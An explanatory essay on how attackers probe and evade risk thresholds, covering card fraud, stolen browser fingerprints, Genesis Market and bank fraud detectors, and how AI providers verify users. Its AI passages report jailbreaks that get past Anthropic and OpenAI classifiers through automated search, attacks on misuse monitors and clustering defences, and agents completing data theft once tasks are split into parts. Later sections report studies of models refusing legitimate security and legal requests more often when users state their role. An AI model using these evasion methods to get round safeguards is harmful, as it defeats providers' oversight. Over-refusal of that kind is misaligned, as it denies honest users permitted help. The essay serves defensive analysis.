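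A yes-or-no answer can be surprisingly informative. If a shop accepts payments up to some secret limit between €0 and €1,000, ten well-chosen attempts are enough to find it to the nearest euro, because each one halves the remaining range. Lowd and Meek proved results of this kind for filters that add up weighted features:

- **If the features are numbers**, the attacker can get as close as they like to the cheapest successful version.
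- **If each feature is either present or absent**, such as a word, and every change costs the same, the attacker can find a version that costs at most twice the minimum.

In both cases, the number of attempts remains manageable because it grows only polynomially with the number of features, even though just finding out whether a particular word matters to the filter can be intractable. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) extended the theory to a wider family of classifiers.

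Lowd and Meek also tested two spam filters, which they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer sent variants to a test account and saw which ones arrived.

| Words the spammer could change | Typical attempts, first filter | Typical attempts, second filter |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| The 1,000 most common | 25,000 | 10,000 |

In over half of the successful searches, the result cost at most 17% more than the minimum, and the worst result cost 50% more. But the search failed at the start in 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second, because the spammer never found a word that changed the outcome.

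How well a hidden threshold resists probing depends largely on how many attempts an attacker can make and how much money, time or risk each one involves. A spammer might well manage 10,000 attempts, more than an airline passenger could. Keeping the list of features secret helps less if attackers can guess enough of them.

### Guesses spread over many shops

The obvious remedy is to limit the number of attempts, but attackers may be able to continue elsewhere. In *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, Ali, Arief and colleagues (2017) used their own payment cards to demonstrate this on online shops. Most shops limited the number of wrong guesses at a card's details, typically to between six and ten. But each shop counted only the guesses made on its own site, so an attacker who reached the limit could move to another shop. At ten guesses each, a hundred shops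 would be enough to try every three-digit security code.

The shops also asked for different details. Some required only the card number and expiry date, while others required the security code too. An attacker could therefore find the expiry date first, in at most 60 guesses, and then the code, in at most 1,000, for a total of 1,060. If every shop had required both, the attacker would have had to guess them together, which could have taken up to 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 attempts. The weakness came from the differences between the shops, so the attack could work without any of them making a serious mistake.

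The limits worked when one party could see all the guesses. Mastercard's central network detected the attack after fewer than ten attempts, even when they came from several shops. Visa's network didn't stop it. According to Threatpost, Visa replied that the researchers had ignored its fraud-prevention systems. But the researchers had obtained the details of all their own Visa test cards. The attack also failed at the 47 shops that used 3-D Secure, because the card's bank sees every request.

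Ali and colleagues warned 36 of the affected shops, and eight changed their systems within four weeks. Four tightened their limits on attempts, and two slowed their replies after several wrong guesses. The other two also asked for the customer's address, which may have made matters worse because it gave attackers another place to test addresses. No single shop could fix the problem, since attackers could keep using the others.

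### What a refusal gives away

When an AI refuses a request, the user learns immediately that the request crossed a threshold. Anthropic's label identifies the classifier responsible, which helps honest customers but also lets attackers see which safeguard to try to get around.

At the airport, the test and the attack are separate events, and the attack can end in prison. With an AI model, a successful test may itself deliver the dangerous answer, and a user who is refused loses a few seconds. Users therefore face little of the deterrence that Martonosi and Barnett describe, unless the provider acts on repeated refusals.

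In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute got past leading classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI with an automated search whose only feedback was whether each request had been flagged. It took 660,000 requests and $330 against Anthropic's, and 800,000 requests and $210 against OpenAI's. The researchers needed months to develop the method, and they used accounts exempt from bans. They expect that ordinary accounts would have been banned for the many flags. A few hundred dollars is hardly an obstacle, so a provider has to rely on noticing the requests.

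### Random checks

When searches are random, attackers can't use test flights to learn who will be searched next. But random searches bother honest people as often as attackers, and they need a penalty to be effective. An AI user whose request fails a random check can send it again. If the provider checks 8% of requests, a single request has a 92% chance of avoiding a check, but the chance that 20 in a row all avoid one is only about 19%. Random checks are therefore better at catching a long series of attempts than a single one, provided that the provider acts on what it finds.

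A provider can also switch at random between different classifiers, which makes it harder to learn the rule from its decisions. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a defender can efficiently learn to separate good cases from bad ones, an attacker can efficiently learn the defender's rule by observing enough of its decisions. Switching between two classifiers leaves the attacker with an unavoidable error of

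*D* × min(*p*, 1 − *p*),

where *D* is the share of cases on which the classifiers disagree and *p* is the probability of using the first. If they disagree on 10% of cases and the defender uses each half the time, even the attacker's best prediction is wrong 5% of the time.

That isn't much, and it shrinks as the classifiers improve, because two accurate classifiers mostly agree. Using a worse classifier would confuse attackers more, but it would also make more mistakes about everyone else. Vorobeychik and Li found that a defender facing targeted attacks should use both equally often. Against indiscriminate attacks, the defender should usually use only the more accurate one.

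Secret randomness is more useful when attackers can practise in private. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, point out that many monitors for AI misuse are openly available and always give the same result for the same input. An attacker can test requests against a copy without the provider seeing them, so neither a limit on attempts nor a ban would help. They trained a model so that its internal activity follows a secret pattern whenever an answer breaks the rules. Attacks rehearsed on a substitute evaded every other monitor they tested at least 79% of the time. Checking for the secret pattern more than halved that rate, with the same 1% rate of false alarms, though many attacks still succeeded.

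### Hiding or delaying the outcome

Chakrabarti and Strauss recommended that if the government kept CAPS, passengers shouldn't be able to tell whether it had flagged them. This is easy for checked luggage, since staff can use a better scanner out of sight. For passengers, they suggested a combined metal detector and X-ray machine, with an X-ray that an officer could discreetly switch on. If the group can't tell whether CAPS flagged its members, it learns nothing from its test flights, and the profile stays as accurate as it was.

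A refusal is harder to hide, because the user can see that the answer is missing. A provider could instead silently send risky requests to a fallback model. An attacker might take some time to notice, but so might an honest engineer, who could rely on a poor repair in the meantime. I think OpenAI was right to disclose the switch when it used a fallback for GPT-5.3-Codex. Secrecy also prevents people from contesting mistakes and is hard to reconcile with any right to an explanation.

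A provider can tell a user that it is refusing a request without giving the reason, such as which classifier or words triggered the refusal. That gives an attacker less to work with, though Lowd and Meek showed that a bare yes or no can be enough.

Another option is to delay the outcome. The two shops that slowed their replies made guessing more tedious without setting a fixed limit, and honest customers who typed everything correctly didn't have to wait. An AI provider could refuse a request immediately but wait a few days before suspending the account, so the user wouldn't know which request had caused the suspension. However, an attacker could keep trying in the meantime.

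### Counting attempts across accounts

If a provider allowed each account 1,000 requests a day, a search of 660,000 requests would take almost two years with one account but only a day with 660. Like the shops' limits on guesses, a limit for each account works only if attackers can't easily get more accounts.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries (2025)* acknowledges this weakness in its own defence, which needs a stable identifier, such as an account, to link a user's activity. It adds that creating and switching between accounts may itself look unusual to the provider. Identity checks should also help, because a passport is harder to replace than an email address.

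*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists repeated attempts to get around refusals among the things companies should monitor. But a defender who follows OpenAI's advice to rephrase a blocked question produces a similar pattern, at least for the first few attempts, so it would be unfair to treat two or three reworded questions like several thousand.

A provider can also group similar requests from all its users. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a second AI model judges whether each group looks like an attack. Judging groups instead of individual requests reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 77% to 0%, and of another from 80% to 9%.

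The improvement came with more false positives, as the system blocked 3.5% of ordinary requests, up from 0.35%. Sabolić and colleagues think better instructions for the second model might lower this rate, but they haven't tested this.

Attackers could also adapt. The researchers designed new attacks on the grouping, which succeeded on up to 100% of the harmful requests they tried. In another test, an attacker who sent only 0.1% of the traffic got the system to block ordinary users, raising the false positive rate by about five percentage points. This could force a provider to switch the defence off. The researchers attacked their own versions of such systems, not any company's, and they note that other ways of linking requests may not have the same weaknesses. Their results suggest that grouping works much better against existing attacks than against people who know about it.

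That makes the basic check important for AI as well. A provider has to run it on everything, so it must use little computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, instead of having a second large model read the conversation. When both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the classifier detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the test, compared with 72.7% for a large model. It reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6%, though it needed an additional graphics processor. In Martonosi and Barnett's terms, this would be a large increase in *p*₁, but the test doesn't show how much of it would remain once attackers had practised against the classifier.

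## Faking or stealing the signs of trust

Once attackers know which signals lower a risk score, they can try to supply those signals by copying them from a victim or buying copies from criminals who collect them in bulk.

### Copying a victim's browser

Some websites recognise returning customers by a browser fingerprint, a set of measurements such as the browser version, the installed fonts and exactly how the device draws a test image. If the fingerprint matches an earlier login, the site may skip the second login factor. But any website can take these measurements, including a fake one set up to steal passwords.

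In *Phish in Sheep's Clothing* (2022), Lin, Ilia and colleagues tested whether a copied fingerprint would get an attacker past the extra check. They examined 300 popular sites and found that only 16 used fingerprints to recognise a device. The others relied on cookies. Fingerprints were much more common where money was at stake. Six of the 12 banking and tax sites used them, compared with 10 of the other 288.

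The basic test had five steps:

1. The researchers logged in from a Mac laptop, which played the victim's computer, until the site recognised it.
2. They logged in from a Windows laptop that the site had never seen, and confirmed that it asked for a second factor.
3. They deleted the cookies on the Mac. If the site still recognised the Mac, it was probably using the fingerprint.
4. They visited their own imitation phishing page with the Mac. The page took the same measurements as the real site.
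5. They logged in from the Windows laptop with the right password and the copied measurements. The attack succeeded if the site didn't ask for a second factor.

The copies fooled 10 of the 16 services, including a bank, a credit card company and a cryptocurrency trading service. At nine of them, the attacker's laptop avoided two-factor authentication. The tenth only emailed customers about logins from new devices, and the copy prevented the email. The results depended on how each service treated the IP address:

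| What the service required | Services | Fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the address | 5 | 5 |
| An address in the victim's city | 2 | 2 |
| A familiar address, but it accepted a false statement of the address | 3 | 3 |
| An address that the victim had really used before | 6 | 0 |

The fingerprint alone did not protect any of these accounts, because an attacker can change whatever the user's device reports. Three services also relied on the attacker's browser to report the address, which they could have observed directly.

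Most real phishers weren't yet able to carry out the whole attack. Lin and colleagues analysed the code of phishing pages and found that 74% of those in a sample from 2018 and 2019 collected some fingerprint data, as did 91% of those in a sample from 2020 and 2021. Few collected everything the attack required, but a growing number of pages aimed at certain financial institutions did.

### Genesis Market

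Criminals could buy device fingerprints instead of collecting them. Genesis Market, which opened in March 2018, sold stolen passwords together with the cookies and fingerprint of the victim's device. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Marketplace Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the market had offered data from over 1.5 million infected computers, including more than 80 million login credentials.

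Buyers also received a custom browser that imitated the victim's. Europol's *Takedown of notorious hacker marketplace selling your identity to criminals* (2023) explains that the browser let buyers enter an account without setting off checks for a new location, browser or operating system. The market notified buyers when a victim changed a password. Prices ranged from $0.70 to several hundred dollars, and the most expensive profiles gave access to online bank accounts. Police forces from 17 countries shut the market down on 4 April 2023 and arrested 119 people.

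Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, watched the market for 161 days in 2021. Their paper gives it a false name, but their slides identify it as Genesis Market. They obtained six accounts, recorded a random sample of new profiles each night and checked on later days which ones were still listed. The market removed profiles after a sale, so a missing profile had usually been bought.

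Profiles cost $21 on average, and the ones that sold cost $26. Campobasso and Allodi estimate that the market listed about 98,000 profiles in this period and sold at least 20,000, for a total of between $540,000 and $715,000. Criminals in Google's research charged about $750 to break into one particular account. A Genesis buyer had to choose from the victims on offer and do the rest of the work, but paid only about $26 for most of the signals used to score a login.

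Buyers were selective. European victims made up 62% of the sampled profiles but only 44% of the sales, while North Americans made up 12% of the profiles and 35% of the sales. Campobasso and Allodi's statistical model explained about 28% of the variation in what sold. The browser and its cookies accounted for roughly 40% of the explained variation, the operating system for 17%, the wealth of the victim's country for 9%, the stolen passwords for 6% and the price for 3%.

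Buyers may have cared more about the means of getting past a login score than about the number of accounts they could enter, but there are other possible explanations. Chrome profiles could have sold well because the market's own software was made for Chrome, and most profiles may have had enough passwords. Buyers also wanted fresh data, and 58% of the sales the researchers observed took place within a day of listing.

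The market showed which websites each profile gave access to, so a company could have looked for its employees' accounts without buying anything. A company that found one would have to act within hours, and Campobasso and Allodi suggest temporarily requiring a second factor at every login.

### Detecting a copied browser

Closing Genesis Market didn't remove the software that criminals use to load stolen profiles. In *Browser Polygraph*, Kalantari, Zaeifi and colleagues (2024) examined several of these "fraud browsers" and found that many can be detected because they report the victim's browser version but behave like a different one. For example, a browser might identify itself as a recent Firefox while offering websites the set of functions of an old Chrome.

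Browser Polygraph counts some of these functions and compares the result with the version the browser reports. It assigns a higher risk score to a bigger mismatch. The check takes six milliseconds and one kilobyte of data. It reveals little about the user, since only 0.3% of the fingerprints it collected were unique.

Kalantari and colleagues tried it on 205,000 logged-in sessions at a large financial company in 2023, and it flagged 897. The company's own systems linked 2% of the flagged sessions to a suspected account takeover within 72 hours, compared with 0.43% of all sessions. Among the highest-scoring flagged sessions, the share was 5.8%.

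A flag is therefore useful evidence, but not nearly enough to justify blocking a customer. Updates and browser extensions can also cause a mismatch. The tool flagged about 880 of 205,000 sessions (0.43%), but only about 18 of the 897 takeovers (2%). Many of the takeovers it missed probably didn't involve a badly disguised browser.

In a separate test with four fraud browsers, the tool detected between 67% and 84% of the disguises. It wasn't designed to catch criminals who copy the victim's browser completely or use a genuine browser of the right version. New browser releases also change the normal pattern. The tool recognised new versions of the main browsers for about three and a half months before it needed retraining.

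Even an imperfect detector can make copying harder, because criminals must buy better software or take more care. Whether they bother depends on how much the account is worth to them.

### When a signal is worth faking

Economists and computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players, the Jury and the Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and can then change some of their characteristics before the Jury applies it. Like Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, the Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than being accepted is worth.

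Their example is a school that admits pupils by the number of books in their homes, which predicts success at school quite well. Parents who learn this can fill the attic with unread books. The number then predicts a child's success much less well, although nobody has lied.

The school can defend itself by requiring more books. Suppose it wants families with at least 150 books, a book costs €2, and a place at the school is worth just under €200 to every family. Any family would then buy up to 99 books to get in, so the school has to require 249. This keeps out families who started with fewer than 150, but those who had exactly 150 must now buy 99 books they don't need. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) points out that such defences burden the people being judged, and that this can make a classifier more unfair. Here, a family with 150 books and no spare money loses its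 place.

Hardt and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs are this simple, but that the problem is intractable for some more complicated costs. They tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even if spammers changed their messages only a little. In one experiment in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), the accuracy of a rule that ignored such changes fell from 81% to about 54% once people could adapt, when guessing would have achieved 50%.

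In an invented example, 1,000 users ask an AI provider for attack code, of whom 900 are honest and 100 are malicious. An answer is worth €200 to most of the malicious users. The provider considers two signals. One is the job a user states in the prompt, which costs nothing to fake, and the other is an employer the provider confirms, which costs €1,000 to fake.

At first, users gain nothing by stating a job or by having an employer the provider can confirm. In this period, 720 honest users and only four malicious ones state a job. The provider could confirm an employer for 450 honest users and for five malicious ones, who really do work for a security company. The stated job looks like the better signal because it covers more honest users and fewer malicious ones.

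The provider then announces that it will answer everyone who shows the signal. All 1,000 users state a job, but only five more malicious users, to whom the answer is worth €5,000, pay to fake an employer.

| Signal | Honest users who show it | Malicious users who show it | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated job, before the reward | 720 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Stated job, after the reward | 900 | 100 | 10% |
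| Confirmed employer, before the reward | 450 | 5 | 1.1% |
| Confirmed employer, after the reward | 450 | 10 | 2.2% |

The stated job no longer helps, because 10% of all users were malicious to begin with. The confirmed employer still helps, but less than before.

A provider can express this as a weight:

weight = *h* / (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *g*)

Here *h* is the share of honest users who show the signal, *m* is the share of malicious users who would have it anyway, and *g* is the share of the other malicious users who would gain more from faking it than they would spend. A weight of 1 means the signal provides no evidence. The weight of the stated job falls from 20 to 1, and the weight of the confirmed employer falls from 10 to 5. A provider that learns its weights from data collected before the reward will trust the stated job far too much.

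As a rule of thumb, the harder a signal is to fake, the more it should count. It has to be hard for attackers to produce, but not for honest users. The effort of faking it also has to be large compared with the gain, so a signal that is good enough for a small favour may be useless for a large one. That effort can change over time. Copying another user's browser once took some skill, until Genesis Market offered copies for $26.

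### Ranking the signals that an AI provider sees

No study has measured the price of faking each signal to an AI provider, but a rough order is clear enough:

| Signal | How an attacker could get it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Type a sentence | None |
| Account history | Use an account normally for a while, or take over an old one | Time |
| Payment details | Use a stolen or borrowed card | The card's owner or bank may notice |
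| Verified identity | Forge a document, or pay somebody to apply | A real person may be traceable |
| Verified organisation | Set up a false company, or get hired by a real one | Money, planning and several independent records |

The middle of the table is debatable, because a stolen card may well be easier to get than a months-long history of ordinary use. Both can support a decision, but neither shows what the user does for a living.

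Providers already make the last two signals harder to fake. Anthropic requires individual applicants to its Cyber Verification Program to have the physical identity document, not a photocopy, and may ask for a live selfie. OpenAI also checks a government document, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the company considers other signals, such as the health of the user's device.

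Anthropic requires a costly signal from small companies that test other people's security. A firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also supply a client reference or a redacted contract or report from the past 12 months. An established firm already has most of this, while a criminal would have to start planning a year ahead and find two qualified accomplices. A criminal who already works at such a firm could still get through.

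### What a stated job does to an AI model's answers

A stated job takes no effort to fake, so it should have little influence on how models handle dangerous requests. But models react to it inconsistently.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 21.8% of the requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. Among requests containing words associated with attacks, the models refused 50% of those with a statement of permission and 28.7% of those without one.

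Students may have mentioned permission mainly when a request looked risky, which would explain part of the difference. The researchers therefore reworded refused requests to leave out the permission, and the refusal rate for these tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence but not conclusive, because the models might have accepted some of these requests on a second attempt even without the rewording.

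Campbell and colleagues suggest that the statement may alert a model to a sensitive topic, or that the model has learned to associate it with attackers who make false claims. The second explanation would make some sense if malicious users claim permission more often than honest ones, because the weight in the formula would then be below 1 and the claim would be a reason for suspicion. But every request in the competition was legitimate, so the only effect there was to penalise students for explaining themselves.

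Claiming to work in law can also make models refuse harmless questions more often. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, gave four small models innocent requests that sounded alarming, with and without an introduction from someone in the legal profession. The introduction generally made refusals between two and 20 times as common in three of the models and hardly affected the fourth, Qwen 3. Introductions from a supreme court's lawyer tended to get more refusals than those from an ordinary defence lawyer.

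A further test used passages from real Swiss court judgments. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of the English passages without the supreme court introduction and 69% with it. Adding the introduction raised the refusal rate of another model, Apertus, from 1.1% to 19.3% in French but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. A sensible policy would not treat the same lawyer so differently in two languages. These are small models that people run on their own computers, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

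In other settings, a stated profession makes models less cautious. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) presented 41 models with the same mental health cases from the point of view of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but only 66% of those to clinicians. This is mostly reasonable, since clinicians rarely need that advice. Someone faking the role would also gain little if the only change is that the model leaves the advice out.

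Users can be more tempted to fake a sign of trust when the model would otherwise withhold something. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested risky requests related to eating disorders. Falsely claiming to be a professional made Qwen substantially more willing to help, while Gemma still mostly refused. Someone with an eating disorder may badly want such help and can easily make the false claim.

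Models can also respond to personal details that have nothing to do with permission. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) found that the prestige of a user's stated occupation predicted how safely models answered illicit requests. Models also gave more improper help to users who said they were older. A stated age isn't evidence of good intentions, and anyone can lie about it.

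Despite these results, a model can still use what people say about themselves. For example, it can use a stated job to decide how technical an explanation should be. But where a wrong answer could do serious harm, the provider should rely on something it has checked.

### Stealing and renting trusted accounts

Requiring a verified account stops people from gaining trust through a claim anyone could make, but accounts can be stolen. A signal is only as hard to fake as the easiest way to get it, and an attacker who can't forge a company's records may be able to steal an employee's password.

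In the invented example above, faking a confirmed employer cost €1,000. If stolen accounts with a confirmed employer became available for €100, every malicious user would find it worthwhile to buy one. The users with a confirmed employer would then include 450 honest users and 100 malicious ones, a malicious share of 18%. That is higher than the 10% among all users because half of the honest users have no confirmed employer. Checking the documents would therefore no longer help, even though they would be as hard to forge as before.

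A stolen account also gives a thief more than one answer. The thief can keep using it until somebody notices, or sell it. If a provider gives its trusted users more powerful models, their accounts become more valuable to steal, so the provider has to protect them better than ordinary accounts.

A verified tester who needs money could rent out their account or type in requests for a customer. The identity check deters this somewhat, because the provider knows whom to hold responsible if it detects the misuse.

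### Stronger logins for trusted users

OpenAI responded by separating the identity check from the later protection of the account. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announces a setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys. A passkey is a cryptographic credential that a device uses to log in to a website, so the user has no password to give away. The setting also shortens login sessions and alerts users to new logins.

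It also removes account recovery by email and text message, because a thief who controls the victim's email could otherwise reset the login. Users need backup keys instead. If they lose those as well, OpenAI's support staff can't help them recover the account, which is a serious drawback for a forgetful but honest user.

OpenAI first announced that individuals with access to its most permissive security models would have to turn this on from 1 June 2026. Since 1 September, according to Biometric Update, individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber have needed a passkey stored on a physical device. Those without one can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard access. Under the April rules, organisations could instead attest that their own login system resists phishing.

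The choice of a physical key fits Google's data, in which such keys stopped every attack. A key also makes renting less convenient, because only one person at a time can hold it, whereas somebody can sell the same password to 100 people.

Anthropic is tightening its rules as well. Its lowest tier, Defense Access, has required organisations to use two or more login factors and to replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends in place of a login, and anyone who copies it can use it. From 15 December 2026, the tier will also require phishing-resistant login methods and ban long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends using short-lived credentials instead, so that a stolen one soon stops working.

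The higher tiers have stricter conditions:

| Tier | Security that the organisation must confirm |
|---|---|
| Defense Access, from 15 December | Phishing-resistant login and no long-lived API keys |
| Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant login, company email accounts, devices under the organisation's control, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks |
| Specialized Access | All of the Red Team conditions, plus a single company-wide login and managed devices with protection against malicious software |

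The rules become stricter as the access becomes more dangerous, as the theory recommends. However, Anthropic relies on organisations to attest to many of these conditions, and a false attestation is fairly easy to make. Anthropic can enforce some conditions directly. For example, a workspace in its developer console stays inactive until its API key settings meet the requirements.

Stronger logins don't protect the session that follows. Genesis Market sold cookies as well as passwords, and a thief with a cookie from an active session may be able to get in without logging in. Lin and colleagues tested this at one of the 16 services they studied. The service first blocked them because they connected from an unfamiliar address, but it later dropped that check, and the stolen cookies then worked from anywhere. Shorter sessions give a thief less time, and protection against malicious software makes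 cookies harder to steal.

Neither measure stops an account holder who is willing to rent out their access. Background checks may exclude some of these people, but the provider also has to look at how an account is used after login. Anthropic normally keeps data from everyone in the programme to help it monitor misuse, though some organisations are exempt.

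## Staying under the threshold by splitting tasks and building a good record

US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Someone who doesn't want to explain $45,000 in cash can deposit $9,000 on each of five days. If the bank looks at each deposit separately, it finds nothing to report. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is itself a crime, even if the money was obtained legally.

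Unlike a copied browser or a false employer, a split deposit involves nothing fake. Each deposit is small and comes from the account holder, so a stronger identity check wouldn't expose the scheme, and the bank has to add up the deposits to detect it.

Another attack, which lenders call bust-out fraud, exploits systems that reward good behaviour. A borrower opens a credit card, makes ordinary purchases and repays them on time until the lender raises the limit. The borrower then spends up to the new limit within a few days and disappears.

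In an invented example, a card starts with a limit of €1,000, which rises by €750 a month for a year to €10,000. A fraudster spends €50 a month to look like a good customer, so waiting the full year costs €600 and adds €9,000 to the amount they can steal. Waiting is profitable as long as the limit rises by more than €50 a month, and almost all lenders raise good customers' limits faster than that.

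*TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a study of payment risk, describes a similar pattern called "account warming", in which a fraudster slowly builds up routine-looking activity before a final spree. It contrasts warming with evasion, in which a fraudster quickly changes cards or timing after a rejection. In one part of its data, where evasion-type histories dominated, the median time between a rejection and the next adjusted attempt was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours in the rest of the data. The data also included legitimate histories that resembled warming, since a fraudster may do exactly what a careful new customer does until the spree begins.

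### Robbing a bank account in instalments

Outsiders rarely get to test such attacks on banks. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) found few studies of attacks on fraud detectors and notes that confidentiality keeps researchers from sharing results. However, Carminati, Santini and colleagues had two sets of real transfers from a large banking group for *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020). One covered 53,243 customers in 2012 and 2013, and the other 58,481 customers in 2014 and 2015.

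The bank had removed all frauds from the data, so the researchers added artificial ones designed with banking experts. Some of these split a theft into small transfers, for example taking €10,000 in a day through 24 hourly transfers of about €417. The researchers trained five detectors on this data and also tested Banksealer, a system the bank used. Each detector flagged the most suspicious 1% of transfers, about as many as the bank's staff could inspect.

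The simulated attacker could make transfers from the victim's account and had seen one month of the victim's past transfers. In the basic version, the attacker knew nothing about the detector but had the older set of bank data. The attacker used that data to train a substitute detector, tested transfers with different amounts and times on it, and sent only those it accepted.

The researchers compared several ways of dividing the theft. The table shows how often the bank noticed the attack on a given victim and what share of the intended sum the attacker got. Shares are easier to compare than euros because the attacker aimed for €4 million from 80 victims with the smaller transfers and €24 million from 320 victims with the larger ones.

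| Detector | 20 transfers of €2,500: noticed | Share stolen | 5 transfers of €15,000: noticed | Share stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 93% | 16% | 68% | 34% |
| Hybrid that learns from analysts' feedback | 100% | 8% | 36% | 49% |
| Neural network | 44% | 40% | 22% | 58% |
| Banksealer | 6% | 54% | 26% | 49% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | 0% | 58% | 5% | 67% |

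Splitting the theft into more transfers made it riskier against the two best detectors, since the attacker had to get past them more often. Their inputs also included the number of transfers the customer had made in the past week and month. But the logistic regression used the same inputs as the random forest and detected almost nothing, so giving a detector the customer's history isn't enough if the model uses it poorly. Banksealer did badly partly because the researchers kept the bank's own settings, which mainly treated foreign transfers as suspicious.

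An attacker who adapts is much harder to catch. The random forest detected 96% of the ordinary artificial frauds but only 37% to 40% of the transfers that the attacker had first tried on the substitute. Learning which inputs the detector used gave the attacker little further advantage. With complete knowledge of the detector, the attacker was never caught, because they could leave out every transfer it would flag. Even then, when the attacker made large transfers, the random forest limited the theft to €7.7 million, compared with €23.2 million for the logistic regression.

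These results may overstate how vulnerable real banks are. Both datasets came from the same bank, the frauds were artificial, and Carminati and colleagues point out that banks can retrain their detectors on far more data. The attacker also needed a large set of bank records, which is hard to get. Against the random forest, a thief had at best about a one-in-three chance of finishing an attack on a single victim unnoticed.

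In a master's thesis in Milan, Ventura studied attackers who exploit retraining. If the bank accepts a fraudulent transfer as legitimate, the transfer can enter the data for the next version of the detector, which then learns to treat similar transfers as normal. Like a borrower before a bust-out, the thief builds a good record, but this record also changes how the bank judges other customers.

### Running totals in European payment rules

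A system can counter splitting by keeping a running total. European payment rules do this for small payments, which may skip the second login factor even without a risk score. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets these limits:

| | Online payments | Contactless payments in shops |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single payment | €30 | €50 |
| Total of earlier payments since the last full check | €100 | €150 |
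| Or number of earlier payments since the last full check | 5 | 5 |

A payment has to stay within the limit for a single payment and within the limit on either the total amount or the number of payments. Read literally, the rules count only earlier payments, so losses can go somewhat beyond the stated limits. Suppose a thief buys €30 vouchers with a stolen card. If the bank uses the €100 total, the fourth purchase still goes through because the first three add up to only €90. The fifth triggers a check, but the thief already has €120 in vouchers. If the bank counts payments instead, six purchases worth €180 go through.

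Passing the check resets the count to zero, so an honest customer who makes such purchases faces a check only on every fifth or seventh one.

When a customer approves several online payments at once, the regulation also requires the approval code to be specific to the total amount of the batch and to the recipients. The customer agrees to the whole sum, so nobody can hide a large transfer among many small ones or add a recipient afterwards.

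The EU is replacing the law behind these limits. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the new payments package by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, the new regulation will apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after its official publication, so it can't take effect before about the end of April 2028. In *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*, Morrison Foerster expects new technical standards from the European Banking Authority to follow, and those could change the amounts.

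### Ten requests that each pass

An AI provider could keep a similar total. In an invented example, it refuses any request with a risk score above 50. It also asks for a step-up check when an account's total over 30 days goes above 200. A user sends ten requests:

| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 12 | 18 | 25 | 30 | 22 | 28 | 35 | 24 | 31 | 40 |
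| Total so far | 12 | 30 | 55 | 85 | 107 | 135 | 170 | 194 | 225 | 265 |

No single request comes close to the limit of 50, so a provider that doesn't keep a running total would answer all ten. If the provider keeps one, the ninth request triggers the check. IBM's risk budget worked much the same way.

Risk doesn't always add up the way money does. Five deposits of $9,000 total $45,000, but ten pieces of information may each be harmless and together be very dangerous. If each request above had a risk of 2, the total would be only 20, however harmful the combined result. IBM's researchers left this problem open for secret documents. To solve it, the provider has to assess the requests together instead of just adding their scores.

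### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking parts

Several experiments have measured how much splitting helps people misuse AI. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) wrote 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as databases and file storage. The tasks were set in a simulated company and included stealing data, falsifying audit records and changing invoices. The researchers gave seven agents each task whole, then split into an average of six parts. When working on one part, the agents had no memory of the earlier ones.

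Six of the agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but only 6% to 17% of the divided ones, even though refusing any single part counted as refusing the task. They fully completed 43% to 68% of the divided tasks and at most 3% of the whole ones. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused 24% of the whole tasks and 2% of the divided ones. When the agents failed at a divided task, they had usually made a mistake rather than refused.

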